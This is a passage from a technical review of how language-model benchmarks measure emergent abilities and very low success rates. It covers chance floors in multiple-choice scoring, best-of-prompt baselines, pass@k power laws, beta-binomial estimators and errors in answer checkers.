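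Part of the final drop, from shares to accuracy, occurs because each model scores either 0 or 1 on an item, so many models tie. If only the largest of eight models gets an item right, no model outscores a larger one, but the rank correlation between accuracy and compute is only 0.58 because the other seven are tied. Ties don't explain the earlier fall from 90% to 40%.

The result partly answers Wei's objection that smooth measures had not let anyone predict strict scores. On multiple-choice tests, the likelihood of the correct answer changes smoothly, but accuracy also depends on the likelihood of the wrong answers. The likelihood of the correct answer can therefore rise steadily while accuracy stays at 25%, and it doesn't show when accuracy will start to rise.

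### A tipping point under continuous scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo suggested in 2023 that many jumps disappear when performance is measured with continuous metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found tests on which jumps remain even with continuous metrics.

Du and colleagues trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and plotted each copy's test scores against its training loss. Models of different sizes scored about equally well when their loss was equal.

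On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the guessing level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. Those four were MMLU, C-Eval (a collection of Chinese exams), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and at most 500 billion tokens of training, all finished close to the guessing level on these four tests.

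The researchers then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the average probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities for the options and the ideal ones (1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest), so lower is better. Both measures began to improve on guessing at about the same loss as accuracy did. Du and colleagues concluded that continuous metrics cannot remove the tipping point.

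Whether this settles the matter depends on whether the probabilities are shares among the four options. If they are, a chance floor remains, because a model that can't tell the options apart averages 25% whichever letters it prefers. The Brier score does use such shares. Du and colleagues give its guessing level as 0.75, which is (1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25², and this requires four probabilities of 25% that add up to 1. They define the other measure less exactly, but it is very likely a share as well, because they mark a guessing level for it too, and Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues list the paper by Du and colleagues among earlier users of such measures.

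So the likelihood of the correct answers could rise steadily during the flat stretch. Du and colleagues would not count such a rise as progress on the task, because they argue that a multiple-choice test should measure whether a model can distinguish right options from wrong ones. They cite an earlier study by Xia and others, in which correct and incorrect options both became steadily more likely during training, and their likelihoods diverged only towards the end.

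They use the same reasoning against the 2023 paper, in which Brier scores improved smoothly on four BIG-bench tasks. A model that puts all its probability on the first option of every four-option item gets an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that spreads its probability evenly gets 0.75. Lower scores are better, so a model can improve this much without learning anything about the questions. Du and colleagues calculate that only the largest model in the 2023 plot did better than guessing on the four tasks. They assume that the plot divides each Brier score by the number of options, which they inferred from how low the plotted scores were. If they are right, most of the smooth improvement was among models still doing worse than a uniform guess.

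The chance floor is also much less of an obstacle under continuous scoring than under accuracy. When a model spreads its probability fairly evenly across the options, the correct option's share may vary by only a few points between items. With a standard deviation of 5 points, about 70 items are enough to detect a rise in the average share from 25% to 26.5%, compared with 5,200 for the same rise in accuracy. The advantage disappears when a model puts nearly all its probability on one option in every item, because the correct option's share is then close to 0 or 100%, as if the answer were simply marked wrong or right.

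MMLU is also a large test. If the questions are independent, plain accuracy on the 14,042 that Du and colleagues used would usually distinguish a model that knows about 1.2% of the answers from one that only guesses. On the 1,346 questions from C-Eval, the model would need to know about 4%. Guessing noise could therefore hide the first small gains, but only very small ones on MMLU, so the test's resolution is unlikely to explain the tipping point there.

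The prompt format is another possible explanation, since a small model might have learned an answer but not that it should reply with a letter. But Du and colleagues point out that scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar prompt format, improved smoothly from the start. They think the two tests differ because MMLU is harder. It requires knowledge from many school and professional subjects, while the answers in RACE are in the passage.

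Several doubts remain. An average share of 25% may combine items on which the model is improving with items on which it increasingly favours a tempting wrong answer, and only curves for single items would show this. On GSM8K, the flat stretch is an ordinary zero floor, because the answers are open-ended and the researchers applied no continuous measure. With 1,319 problems, a score of zero is compatible with a success rate of about 0.2%. The agreement of four tests on a loss of 2.2 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because one is a translation of another and C-Eval resembles MMLU.

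All the evidence for the threshold also comes from one training recipe. Du and colleagues couldn't look for it in two public model families, Pythia and LLaMA, because the largest Pythia model was still at chance on MMLU and Meta had not released the intermediate versions of LLaMA. Loss values also depend on the training text and the tokenizer, so a loss of 2.2 has no meaning for other models.

From these results, Du and colleagues propose defining an ability as emergent if models with higher training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. With scores rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, performance is zero above a threshold loss η and rises as the loss falls below it. Under the usual scaling law, a model with N parameters has loss L₀ + (N₀/N)^α, where L₀, N₀ and α are constants, so the ability appears at N = N₀(η − L₀)^(−1/α). The onset is therefore sharp as models grow, even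 though loss falls smoothly. But the exact zero above the threshold is an assumption, because we can't tell from the MMLU scores whether a model there knows no answers or one in two hundred.

### Correcting scores and changing the format

The simplest remedy is the standard correction for guessing, (accuracy − g)/(1 − g), where g is the accuracy expected from guessing. It puts tests with different numbers of options on a common scale, but it enlarges the noise as much as the signal. On 100 four-option items, the standard deviation of a guesser's score grows from 4.3 points to 5.8, and detecting a model that knows 2% of the answers still takes 5,200 items.

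Rescaled scores near zero are also hard to plot on a logarithmic scale, because about half of all models that only guess score below zero, and negative numbers have no logarithm. Dropping those scores leaves only the lucky guessers. Krajewski and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by fitting only scores at least five percentage points above random, but on a four-option test that excludes any model that can answer less than about 7% of the items without guessing.

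A second remedy is to compare the likelihoods of the full answer texts instead of the letters A to D. This helps a small model that has not learned the letter format, but the floor stays at 25% because the wrong answers are still part of the comparison. Using the likelihood of the correct text alone removes the floor, but Du and colleagues describe how this measure can improve while the model gets no better at choosing. It is useful as an early sign of change in the model, but is weak evidence of the ability itself.

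The third remedy is to change the question format. In *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted 20 visual tests from a battery that psychologists use on people. They replaced five-option questions with sets of five yes-or-no questions, one per option, and gave credit only if all five answers were right. A model that answers at random then succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, about 3%, instead of 20%. This and similar changes reduced the average guessing score over the 20 tests from 22.47% to 2.89%.

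The gain is smaller than those figures suggest. To detect a model that knows 2% of the items, a five-option test needs about 3,900 items and the split version about 600. But each split item takes five questions, so the model still has to answer about 3,000 questions instead of 3,900. The 3% guessing floor also applies only if the guesser says yes half the time. If exactly one option is correct, a model that randomly says yes a fifth of the time succeeds on 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 8%, of the items.

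Requiring consistent answers does catch models that ignore the question. On three tests that ask whether two figures match, Yuan and colleagues gave models both a statement and its negation. One open model, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, gave the same reply to both every time. That would earn about half marks on an ordinary yes-or-no test with a balanced answer key, but the model scored zero under the consistency requirement.

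The stricter rule also creates a new floor at zero. In each of the card rotation test's 20 groups, a model judges eight drawings of the same card and gets credit only if all eight judgements are right. Yuan and colleagues have since extended their study to models from 2026, and the table shows four OpenAI models in order of release. The last column is the rate for single judgements raised to the eighth power, which is the expected group score if the judgements are independent.

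| Model | Single judgements right | Groups of eight right | Expected for groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.8% | 0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.0% | 5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.1% | 50% | 36% |

The ability seems to appear suddenly with GPT-5.5 when measured by the group score, but the single judgements were already improving. GPT-5.2 got 98 of 160 right. Guessing would produce a score at least that high in only about 0.3% of tests, though eight judgements about one card may not be fully independent. GPT-5.2's expected group score was 2%, which gave it a 67% chance of getting none of the 20 groups right. GPT-5.1 did worse on single judgements but happened to get one group right.

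Yuan and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that weak models' near-zero group scores are what chance performance on single judgements would produce. This fits GPT-4.1 but not GPT-5.2, whose single judgements were above chance. They also note that GPT-5.5 completed more groups than independent judgements would predict, which they take as a sign that each group measures one coherent ability. That may be so, but with independent judgements it would still complete ten or more of the 20 groups about 15% of the time. Reporting both scores, as they do in an appendix, avoids the problem because the group score limits the effect of guessing and the single judgements show progress before any group is complete.

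### The best of several prompts

These calculations all assume that each model takes the test once. In practice, researchers often try several prompts on the same items and report the best score, which raises the score a pure guesser would get. Yauney and Mimno (2024) calculated the size of this increase in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*.

Let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets at most k of n items right. The probability that t independent guessers all get at most k right is F(k)^t, so the best of them gets exactly k with probability F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t. The expected best score is the sum of k/n times this probability over all values of k.

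On a test of 100 two-option items, the best score among ten guessers averages 57.5%. With four options per item, the same formula gives about 32%, which after the usual correction for guessing would look like knowledge of 9% of the items. With 200 guessers instead of ten, the four-option figure rises to about 37%. The effect is far smaller on large tests. On 1,000 four-option items, the best score among ten guessers averages about 27%.

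The effect on significance tests is just as large. A single guesser gets 33 or more of 100 four-option items right in 4.5% of tests, so a researcher using a 5% significance threshold would call that score better than chance. The best of ten guessers scores at least that high 37% of the time.

Yauney and Mimno checked how often this matters with six language models of about 7 billion parameters, on 16 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench with at most 200 items each. They compressed the models to make the tasks harder. In most cases, they tried 200 prompts with different worked examples and kept the best score. Of the 288 best scores, 255 were above the ordinary guessing level, but 56 of those (22%) were no better than the expected best score from as many random guessers as there were prompts. On a multiple-choice version of Emoji Movie with 100 items, this happened in 11 of 18 cases.

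The effect of a prompt search on a scaling curve depends on which models are included in the search. If researchers try ten prompts on every model, the flat part of a four-option curve can rise from 25% towards 32%, which makes weak models look better than guessing. If they try ten prompts only on the largest model, the search alone can produce a jump of up to seven points on 100 items.

The stronger baseline can also be too strict. Different prompts often lead a model to the same answers, so its scores may vary less than those of independent guessers, and a best score below the baseline doesn't prove that the model knows nothing. It is cleaner to choose the prompt on one set of items and measure the score on another, where the ordinary 25% baseline applies again. But splitting a 100-item test in half leaves only 50 items for the final score, and a guesser's score on 50 four-option items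 has a standard deviation of over six percentage points. When a second set was available, Yauney and Mimno found that their baseline was better than the ordinary one at predicting whether the chosen prompt would beat chance on that set.

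## From 2024: estimating very low success rates from few attempts

On tests where guessing scores zero, repeated attempts can measure very low success rates, but lower rates take more attempts to measure. Since 2024, several groups have tried to estimate such rates from far fewer attempts by making assumptions about how difficulty varies across a test.

They usually work with pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts. For an item with success rate p,

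pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The figure for a whole test is the average over its items. It counts any answer the checker accepts, so a rare success may not be a valid solution.

The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to put the observed share of successes in place of p, but the result is too low on average. For an item with p = 1% and 100 recorded attempts, this estimate of pass@100 averages 47% instead of 63%. The standard estimator, which Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, trace to the 2021 paper on HumanEval, is right on average. After s successes in b attempts, it is

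1 − (b − s choose k) / (b choose k).

The fraction is the share of possible sets of k recorded attempts that contain no success. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, the estimate of pass@10 is 19%. But the formula works only for k up to b, so measuring pass@10,000 this way takes at least 10,000 attempts at every item.

Applying the single-item formula to a test's average success rate overestimates pass@100 when items differ in difficulty, because successes on easy items raise the average without making the hard items any easier. Suppose half the items have p = 10% and half have p = 0.1%. After 100 attempts at each item, a model will have solved practically all of the first half and about 10% of the second, so pass@100 is about 55%. The average success rate is 5.05%, for which the formula gives a pass@100 of 99%.

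### A power law in the number of attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues found a regular pattern in pass@k in their 2024 paper *Large Language Monkeys*. As Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, the average over a test's items follows

−ln(pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−α),

where a and α are positive constants that depend on the model and the test. If a is 3 and α is 0.3, each tenfold increase in attempts halves the left-hand side. Pass@k then rises from 5% with one attempt to 22% with ten, 47% with 100 and 69% with 1,000.

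Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this power-law decline in the average is much slower than the decline for any single item. For one item, −ln(pass@k) is close to (1 − p)^k once k is large, which falls exponentially with k. That leaves the question of how a set of exponential curves can average to a power law.

They answer that the test contains many items with success rates near zero. In a made-up test, half of the items have p = 10%, a quarter have p = 1%, an eighth have p = 0.1%, and so on. The table gives the probability that a model has still not solved an item.

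| Attempts | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 65% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% | 99% | 33% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% | 16% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 37% | 8% |

Each group goes from mostly unsolved to almost completely solved within about two rows. But as soon as a model has solved one group, the next accounts for most of the failures. From 100 attempts onwards, the share of unsolved items halves with every tenfold increase in attempts, which is a power law with α = 0.3.

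Schaeffer and colleagues prove two theorems about this. The first gives a sufficient condition. If the density of items near p = 0 is close to c·p^(α − 1), for positive constants c and α, then for large k

−ln(pass@k) ≈ c·Γ(α)·k^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The second theorem is the converse. If −ln(pass@k) approaches a·k^(−α) for large k, then under mild conditions the density near zero must be close to (a/Γ(α))·p^(α − 1). Together they mean that a power law in attempts and a power law in the density of very hard items imply each other.

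The first theorem follows from writing the share of unsolved items as the integral of (1 − p)^k times the density of p. For large k, only items with very small p contribute, and for those (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Substituting p = z/k then turns the integral into c·Γ(α)·k^(−α). When few items are unsolved, their share is nearly equal to −ln(pass@k).

When α = 1, very low success rates are as common as slightly higher ones, and failures fall as 1/k after k attempts. When α is below 1, the density of items grows without limit as the success rate approaches zero, and extra attempts help less.

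To check the explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues used Brown and colleagues' records of Pythia models attempting 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. On every problem, the negative logarithm of pass@k fell exponentially as k increased. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the standard estimator calculates each problem's whole curve from a single count of successes, and any count gives a nearly exponential curve. The distribution of success rates across the 128 problems is better evidence, and it had the long tail towards zero that the theorems require.

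A finite test cannot follow the power law forever, though. If the hardest of the 128 problems has a success rate above zero, failures will eventually fall exponentially, at the rate for that problem. The theorems also do not explain why benchmarks have so many hard items. Schaeffer and colleagues guess that people design benchmarks with a wide spread of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that form a neat pattern.

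### Fitting the distribution of success rates

If the distribution of success rates determines the curve, a researcher can estimate that distribution from a modest number of attempts and calculate pass@k for any k. Schaeffer and colleagues do this by fitting a flexible distribution with two shape parameters and a third parameter for the highest success rate. They needed the third because the highest success rate on any problem was often only about 1% or 10%.

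Success rates below 1 divided by the number of attempts are difficult to estimate. With 100 attempts per item, a measured success rate is either zero or at least 1%, so rates in between can't be measured directly. Schaeffer and colleagues treat all items with rates in this range as one group. They don't estimate each item's rate, and only require the fitted curve to place the right share of items between zero and 1%. The shape of the curve, which the easier items help to determine, then gives an estimate of how the rates are spread within the group.

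The number of items with zero observed successes is only a rough estimate of the size of that group. An item with p = 2% gets zero successes in 100 attempts 13% of the time, and is then wrongly counted in the group. An item with p = 0.5% gets at least one success 39% of the time, and is then wrongly left out.

On synthetic data generated from a known power law, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the new estimator had about a tenth of the relative error in α that came from fitting a line to pass@k itself, or reached the same error with two to four orders of magnitude less sampling. It also did well on synthetic data when they assumed the wrong family of distributions. On the real mathematics problems, they compared the two methods only with all the available attempts, and the estimates of α agreed closely. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that a hundredth of the attempts would have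 been enough.

### Corrections to the fitting methods

Kazdan and colleagues, a team that includes several of the same researchers, used only 1 to 100 attempts per item to predict pass@k for k up to 1,000. They compared the predictions with results from 10,000 attempts per item and found that both earlier methods gave poor predictions.

The usual method, log-log regression, estimates pass@k for every k up to the number of attempts, plots the estimates on logarithmic axes and extends a straight line through them. Kazdan and colleagues object that these points are not independent evidence. For an item with some successes and some failures, the estimate at any one k determines all the others.

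The regression also weights all the points equally, although some are much less precise than others. For one item with p = 1% and 100 attempts, the standard error is 1 percentage point for pass@1 and 48 percentage points for pass@100.

A third problem is that a power law may appear only at large k, beyond the range of the data. In a made-up example, the share of items still unsolved after k attempts is 0.8/k + 0.1/k^0.2. The first term dominates at small k and the second at large k. A power law fitted to the values at 1 and 10 attempts predicts that 0.06% of items will remain unsolved after 10,000 attempts, but the true figure is 1.6%.

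These objections apply to any such regression, but the comparison in the paper may be unfair to Brown and colleagues' law. The law makes the negative logarithm of pass@k a power of k, whereas the regression, as Kazdan and colleagues write it, makes pass@k itself a power of k. In the earlier example with a = 3 and α = 0.3, pass@k is 5% for one attempt and 22% for ten. A straight line through those two points on a log-log plot predicts 99% for 100 attempts and over 400% for 1,000, while the law gives 47% and 69%. Kazdan and colleagues report that the regression often predicted pass rates above 100%, which the law can never do. The regression's poor results are therefore little evidence of how well the law would have forecast.

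Their criticism of the binned fit is more convincing. That method sorts items into bins by their measured success rates and fits a curve to the number in each bin. When Kazdan and colleagues applied it to 10,000 simulated items with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fitted curve placed far too many items near zero. On real data, the method consistently underestimated pass@k for large k.

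Their replacement, the beta-binomial model, needs no bins. It assumes that the success rates of the items come from a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α − 1)·(1 − p)^(β − 1), and that the successes on each item vary by chance around its rate. The probability of s successes in b attempts is then

(b choose s) · Be(α + s, β + b − s) / Be(α, β),

where Be is the beta function, the constant that makes a beta density add up to 1. A zero needs no special treatment. The formula gives the probability that an item from this distribution fails b times, whether because its success rate is tiny or because the model was unlucky. The researcher finds the α and β that make all the recorded counts most probable, and predicts

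pass@k = 1 − Be(α, β + k) / Be(α, β).

For large k, the last term falls as k^(−α), so the fitted α is also the exponent of the power law. Two tests with the same average success rate can differ greatly in α. A beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 9 has an average of 10% and a pass@100 of 92%. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the average is still 10%, but pass@100 is only 41%, because most items have success rates very close to zero.

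Kazdan and colleagues give exact error figures for predicting pass@1,000 in a simulation with 64 items, success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 256 attempts in total. The table shows the mean squared error and its square root, which gives a typical error in percentage points.

| Method | Equal attempts per item | More attempts on hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial | 0.000017 (0.4 points) | 0.000006 (0.2 points) |
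| Binned fit | 0.030 (17 points) | 0.0026 (5 points) |

The binned fit clearly fails here, but the simulation was easy for the beta-binomial model. An even spread is a beta distribution with α = β = 1, so the model's assumption was exactly right. Pass@1,000 is also about 99.9% on such a test, so always predicting 100% would have given a typical error of about 0.3 points, as good as the new method.

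Kazdan and colleagues compare the methods' errors on real mathematics and competitive programming problems. On the mathematics problems, the new method had the lowest error for nearly every budget and every k. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods', so its typical error was less than a third of theirs. They warn that 10,000 attempts per item cannot verify success rates below about 0.01%, and that AI companies may need predictions for far larger k than they tested.

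### Which items should get the attempts

The right-hand column of the table comes from a second change. Once a model has solved an item a few times, more attempts at it add little, because items with p = 25% and p = 75% are both practically certain to be solved within 100 attempts. Kazdan and colleagues therefore always give the next attempt to the item with the fewest successes so far, and break ties by choosing the item with the fewest attempts.

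This resembles PassUntil, but it divides a fixed budget among the items instead of finishing one item before starting the next. The fit remains valid even though the choice of which item to try next depends on earlier successes. That choice depends only on results already recorded, so it doesn't change which α and β make those results most probable.

If the success rates were known in advance, the best allocation would not simply favour the hardest items. For a simpler estimator, Kazdan and colleagues prove that the ideal number of attempts at an item is proportional to

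√(p·(1 − p)^(2k − 1)).

An item should get the most attempts when p = 1/(2k), which is 0.5% for pass@100. Such an item should get almost 5,000 times as many attempts as one with p = 10%, and about 14 times as many as one with p = 0.001%. Within 100 attempts, the easiest item will almost certainly be solved and the hardest almost certainly won't, so neither adds much uncertainty to the estimate. The practical rule cannot distinguish the 0.5% item from the 0.001% item, and keeps giving attempts to items that are very unlikely to be solved.

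In simulations, the rule helped most when a test had many easy items and a few very hard ones. It made little difference when most items were hard, since there were few attempts to save. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that, on their real data, they could not easily separate the rule's contribution from the beta-binomial model's.

Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, arrived at nearly the same procedure, but their aim was to solve as many different items as possible within a budget. Their method attempts each item once, drops the solved items, and repeats with the rest. Kazdan and colleagues' rule visits the items in the same way until every item has at least one success.

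Meir and colleagues compare this with working on each item until it is solved, as PassUntil does. When α is below 1, which they describe as the common case, the average number of attempts needed per item over a large pool is infinite. With α = 0.3, ten times as many attempts would solve only about twice as many items. Going round the items avoids the problem as long as the pool is large, and they prove that no other way of dividing independent attempts solves more items for the same budget. They also estimate α from the records of such a run.

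### Items that the model never solves

All of these fits make an assumption about the items with no successes. A beta distribution gives no weight to a success rate of exactly zero, so the predicted pass@k rises to 100% as k grows, meaning that the model would eventually solve every item.

Some items on a real test may have a true success rate of zero. Krajewski and colleagues also assume that perfect scores are possible when they fit accuracy against training compute, but they note that mislabelled or ambiguous questions can rule out such scores. A limit on answer length can have the same effect. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) shows three answers by one model to the same MATH question. One was correct after 1,478 tokens, one was wrong after 3,032, and the third was unfinished at the 4,096-token limit. If a model needs more tokens than the limit allows, more attempts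 under that limit won't help. Jiang and colleagues therefore fit a single model of answer length and correctness, which gives a success rate for any token limit up to the one they used. They then apply a beta-binomial correction to these rates. They report that the correction improved predictions of pass@k, but only for up to ten attempts per question.

Kazdan and colleagues simulated a test on which half the items had p = 30% and the other half were impossible. The correct pass@1,000 is 50%. When they split a small budget of attempts equally among the items, their method overestimated this figure because it could not distinguish impossible items from hard ones. Concentrating attempts on the unsolved items brought the estimate to 50% much sooner.

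Even then, a beta distribution can approximate a ceiling only if α is very small. With α = 0.05, for example, a tenfold increase in attempts removes just 11% of the remaining failures. The approximation is good enough for predictions near the range of the data, but the error grows as k increases.

Kazdan and colleagues also tried a model with a separate group of items whose success rate is exactly zero. This makes the assumption explicit, but the data provide little evidence of how large that group should be. An AI will fail all 10,000 attempts at an item with p = 0.001% about 90% of the time, so the item usually looks the same as an impossible one. In the made-up test with the halving groups, 8% of items are still unsolved after 10,000 attempts each. The power law predicts that half of these will be solved by 100,000 attempts, but none would be if they were all impossible. The choice between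 these forecasts depends mostly on whether the pattern among the easier items continues at success rates lower than anyone has measured.

### Attempts and training compute

A curve for one model shows what more attempts would achieve, but a forecast of a sudden rise needs to know how the curve changes as models grow. The 2025 study of Pythia models by Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues had fitted a separate curve against compute for each value of k. Krajewski and colleagues combined compute and attempts in one formula for code:

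ln(−ln(pass@k)) = r₀ + r₁·ln C + r₂·ln k + r₃·ln C·ln k.

Here C is training compute and the four r's are constants to fit. For a fixed model, this is Brown and colleagues' power law in attempts. The last term lets the exponent change with compute, because on HumanEval the curves were steeper for models with more training. More training therefore makes each further attempt more useful, as well as raising the success rate of a single attempt.

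Suppose −ln(pass@k) is 3·k^(−0.2) for a small model and 2·k^(−0.4) for a larger one. They score 5% and 14% with one attempt, and 30% and 73% with 100 attempts. The larger model's curve is steeper, which means that fewer items have success rates near zero for that model, according to the theorems about the distribution of success rates.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to models trained with less than 6 × 10²¹ operations and to k of at most 32. On held-out results, the average error was 2.8 percentage points, or 7.9% of the measured pass rate. They do not explain the formula, and they leave its connection with the difficulty of individual items for later work. With at most 32 attempts, the fit also provides little evidence about items with success rates of 0.01%.

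Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, proposes a mechanism for the steepening, in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The learner has to predict a number for each item. The correct values for an item scatter around a mean, widely for hard items and narrowly for easy ones, and an attempt succeeds if a fresh correct value falls close enough to the prediction. Success can then be rare for two reasons: the values for the item scatter widely, or the learner has the mean wrong. For large k, the share of unsolved items is approximately

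P₁·k^(−α₁) + P₂·k^(−γ),

where P₁ and P₂ do not depend on k. The exponent α₁ depends only on how many items are intrinsically hard. The exponent γ is inversely proportional to the learner's average error, so it grows with training. The term that falls more slowly wins at large k, which makes the observed exponent the smaller of α₁ and γ. If α₁ is 0.5 and γ starts at 0.2, the curve begins with an exponent of 0.2. Training that cuts the error to a fifth raises γ to 1, and the observed exponent then stops at 0.5. Further training still reduces failures, but no longer makes the curve steeper.

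The model's prediction stays fixed while the correct value varies from attempt to attempt, whereas a language model gives varying answers to a question with a fixed solution. Levi argues that this difference changes the constants but not the exponents.

In a small test, Levi also trained a small language model on a larger model's solutions to school mathematics questions, using between 10 and 6,309 questions. As the number of questions grew, the pass@k curve became steeper and then levelled off, as predicted. The evidence is limited to one small student model, and Levi presents the extension to large language models as a conjecture. Different items might also be hard for a stronger model, which would change the limit.

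Krajewski and colleagues' formula has no such limit, because its exponent keeps growing with the logarithm of compute. The two accounts agree while models are still improving quickly but differ for well-trained models. Under either account, a forecaster who has measured one model's very low success rates cannot assume that a larger model's curve will have the same slope. The forecaster needs measurements from several model sizes to see how fast the slope is changing.

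## Whether a rare success shows ability or luck

All of these estimates count an answer as a success if the checker accepts it. At very low success rates, a large share of the accepted answers can be lucky guesses, and more attempts make at least one lucky guess more likely. For example, answers on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picks numbers in this range at random is right on 0.1% of attempts. It gets a given item right at least once 12% of the time with 128 attempts, 63% of the time with 1,000, and almost always with 10,000.

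A rare success is much more likely to be luck when there are few possible answers. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. A model with 7 billion parameters solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts. But a program choosing at random among the 30 values would solve about 97% of the problems within 100 attempts, so the model's perfect score is no evidence that it understands probability.

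Real models guess some numbers more often than others, and their guesses are often roughly the right size because of clues in the question. Researchers therefore have to measure the guessing rate rather than calculate it from the number of possible answers.

### Removing guessable items

Hu and colleagues met this problem in their film and date tests. In the film test, the models wrote out a thought before naming a film, and the right title counted wherever it appeared. If the title was a common word, it could appear in the thought by accident, and small and large models passed these items about equally often. Hu and colleagues identified such films with a standard language-processing toolkit and removed them, which eliminated 9 of the original 50.

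A few such items can dominate a test's average when success rates are low. Suppose that models of every size pass the nine common-word titles 5% of the time, and that success on the other 41 films rises from 0.001% for the smallest model to 0.26% for the largest. The average over all 50 films then rises only from 0.90% to 1.11%. Including the nine easy titles would make a 260-fold improvement on the other films look like an increase of about a quarter, so removing them was reasonable.

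In one of the three removed date questions, a meeting has moved to "tomorrow, 10/16/1924", and the model has to give tomorrow's date. The remaining questions may still be guessable. If the answer lies within ten days of a date in the question, a model that picks a date from that range at random will be right about 5% of the time. The largest model in the study succeeded on only 0.35% of attempts, so its steady improvement over the smaller models could partly come from learning to write a plausible date in the right format.

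Removing items after looking at the results can create an apparent improvement where there is none. Suppose a smaller and a larger model are equally good, and each solves 10 of 100 items, with one item in common. A researcher decides that the smaller model must have solved the nine items that only it solved by luck, and drops them. On the remaining 91 items, the larger model still has 10 successes and the smaller one has 1. Hu and colleagues report that they chose the items to drop by looking at the test questions, and that they used a word list for the films. This is much safer than choosing them from the results. It would be safer still to fix the rule before sampling, or to keep the items and accept a title only where the model states its final answer.

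### Errors in the checker

A checker that sometimes accepts bad answers has the same effect as guessing. If a model's true success rate is p and the checker wrongly accepts a share f of bad answers, the observed rate is

p + (1 − p)f.

With f at 1 in 10,000, a model with a true success rate of 1 in 100,000 appears to succeed 0.011% of the time, compared with 0.01% for a model that can't do the task at all. Ten of every eleven answers accepted from the first model are wrong. Such a checker can't support a claimed success rate of 1 in 100,000, because distinguishing the two models would take about six million attempts and the researcher would have to know f to within a few per cent.

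When the checker grades only the final answer, a right answer from bad reasoning also counts towards f. If the possible answers are the whole numbers from 0 to 999, f is about 0.1% for a model that guesses evenly among them.

Wrongly rejecting correct answers is a smaller problem. If the checker rejects a share m of them, the first term becomes p(1 − m). This lowers the observed rate but can't produce successes for a model that has no ability.

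Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found both kinds of error in programming tests. For 35 of the 122 problems they checked in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, at least one solution supplied as correct failed the tests. In SWE-bench Lite, where a model repairs faults in real software, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave different results for the same solution. If a faulty repair passes such tests one run in 50, a model that submits it 250 times will almost certainly get it accepted at least once. Making 250 attempts per problem instead of one raised the share of solved problems from 15.9% to 56%. Brown and colleagues found similar results after removing the unreliable problems, so inconsistent tests don't explain most of that gain.

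Weak models can help estimate f, the chance that the checker accepts a wrong program. All eight Pythia models scored zero on CodeContests, even with 10,000 attempts per problem. Together they failed 80,000 times on each problem, so by the rule of three, f is below about 0.004% for the kind of wrong program these models write. Stronger models write more convincing wrong programs, which the checker may accept more often.

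The Pythia model with 160 million parameters solved 0.27% of the competition problems in MATH with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues suspect that it failed on CodeContests because it had seen too little code in training. Guessing may also explain part of the difference between the two benchmarks, since many MATH answers are small whole numbers, which are easier to guess than a program that passes every test. If so, some of the very low success rates that Schaeffer and colleagues used to explain the power law in attempts are guessing rates. Their theorems would still hold, because they apply to accepted answers of any kind, but the power-law curve would not show how many problems the model can work out.

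### Reading the solutions

Reading the accepted solutions is the direct way to tell whether a rare success shows ability or luck. Brown and colleagues graded 105 solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model, to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. All 105 ended in the answer the benchmark lists as correct. The table groups them by how often the model got the problem right.

| Attempts with the listed answer | Solutions read | Valid reasoning | Flawed reasoning | Listed answer wrong |
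|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10–25% | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 25–75% | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Over 90% of the solutions were valid. The three in the last column all belong to one problem whose listed answer is wrong. The weaker model was marked correct on it because it made a mistake that led to the listed answer. The larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, never gave that answer in 10,000 attempts, and this was the only problem on which it scored zero.

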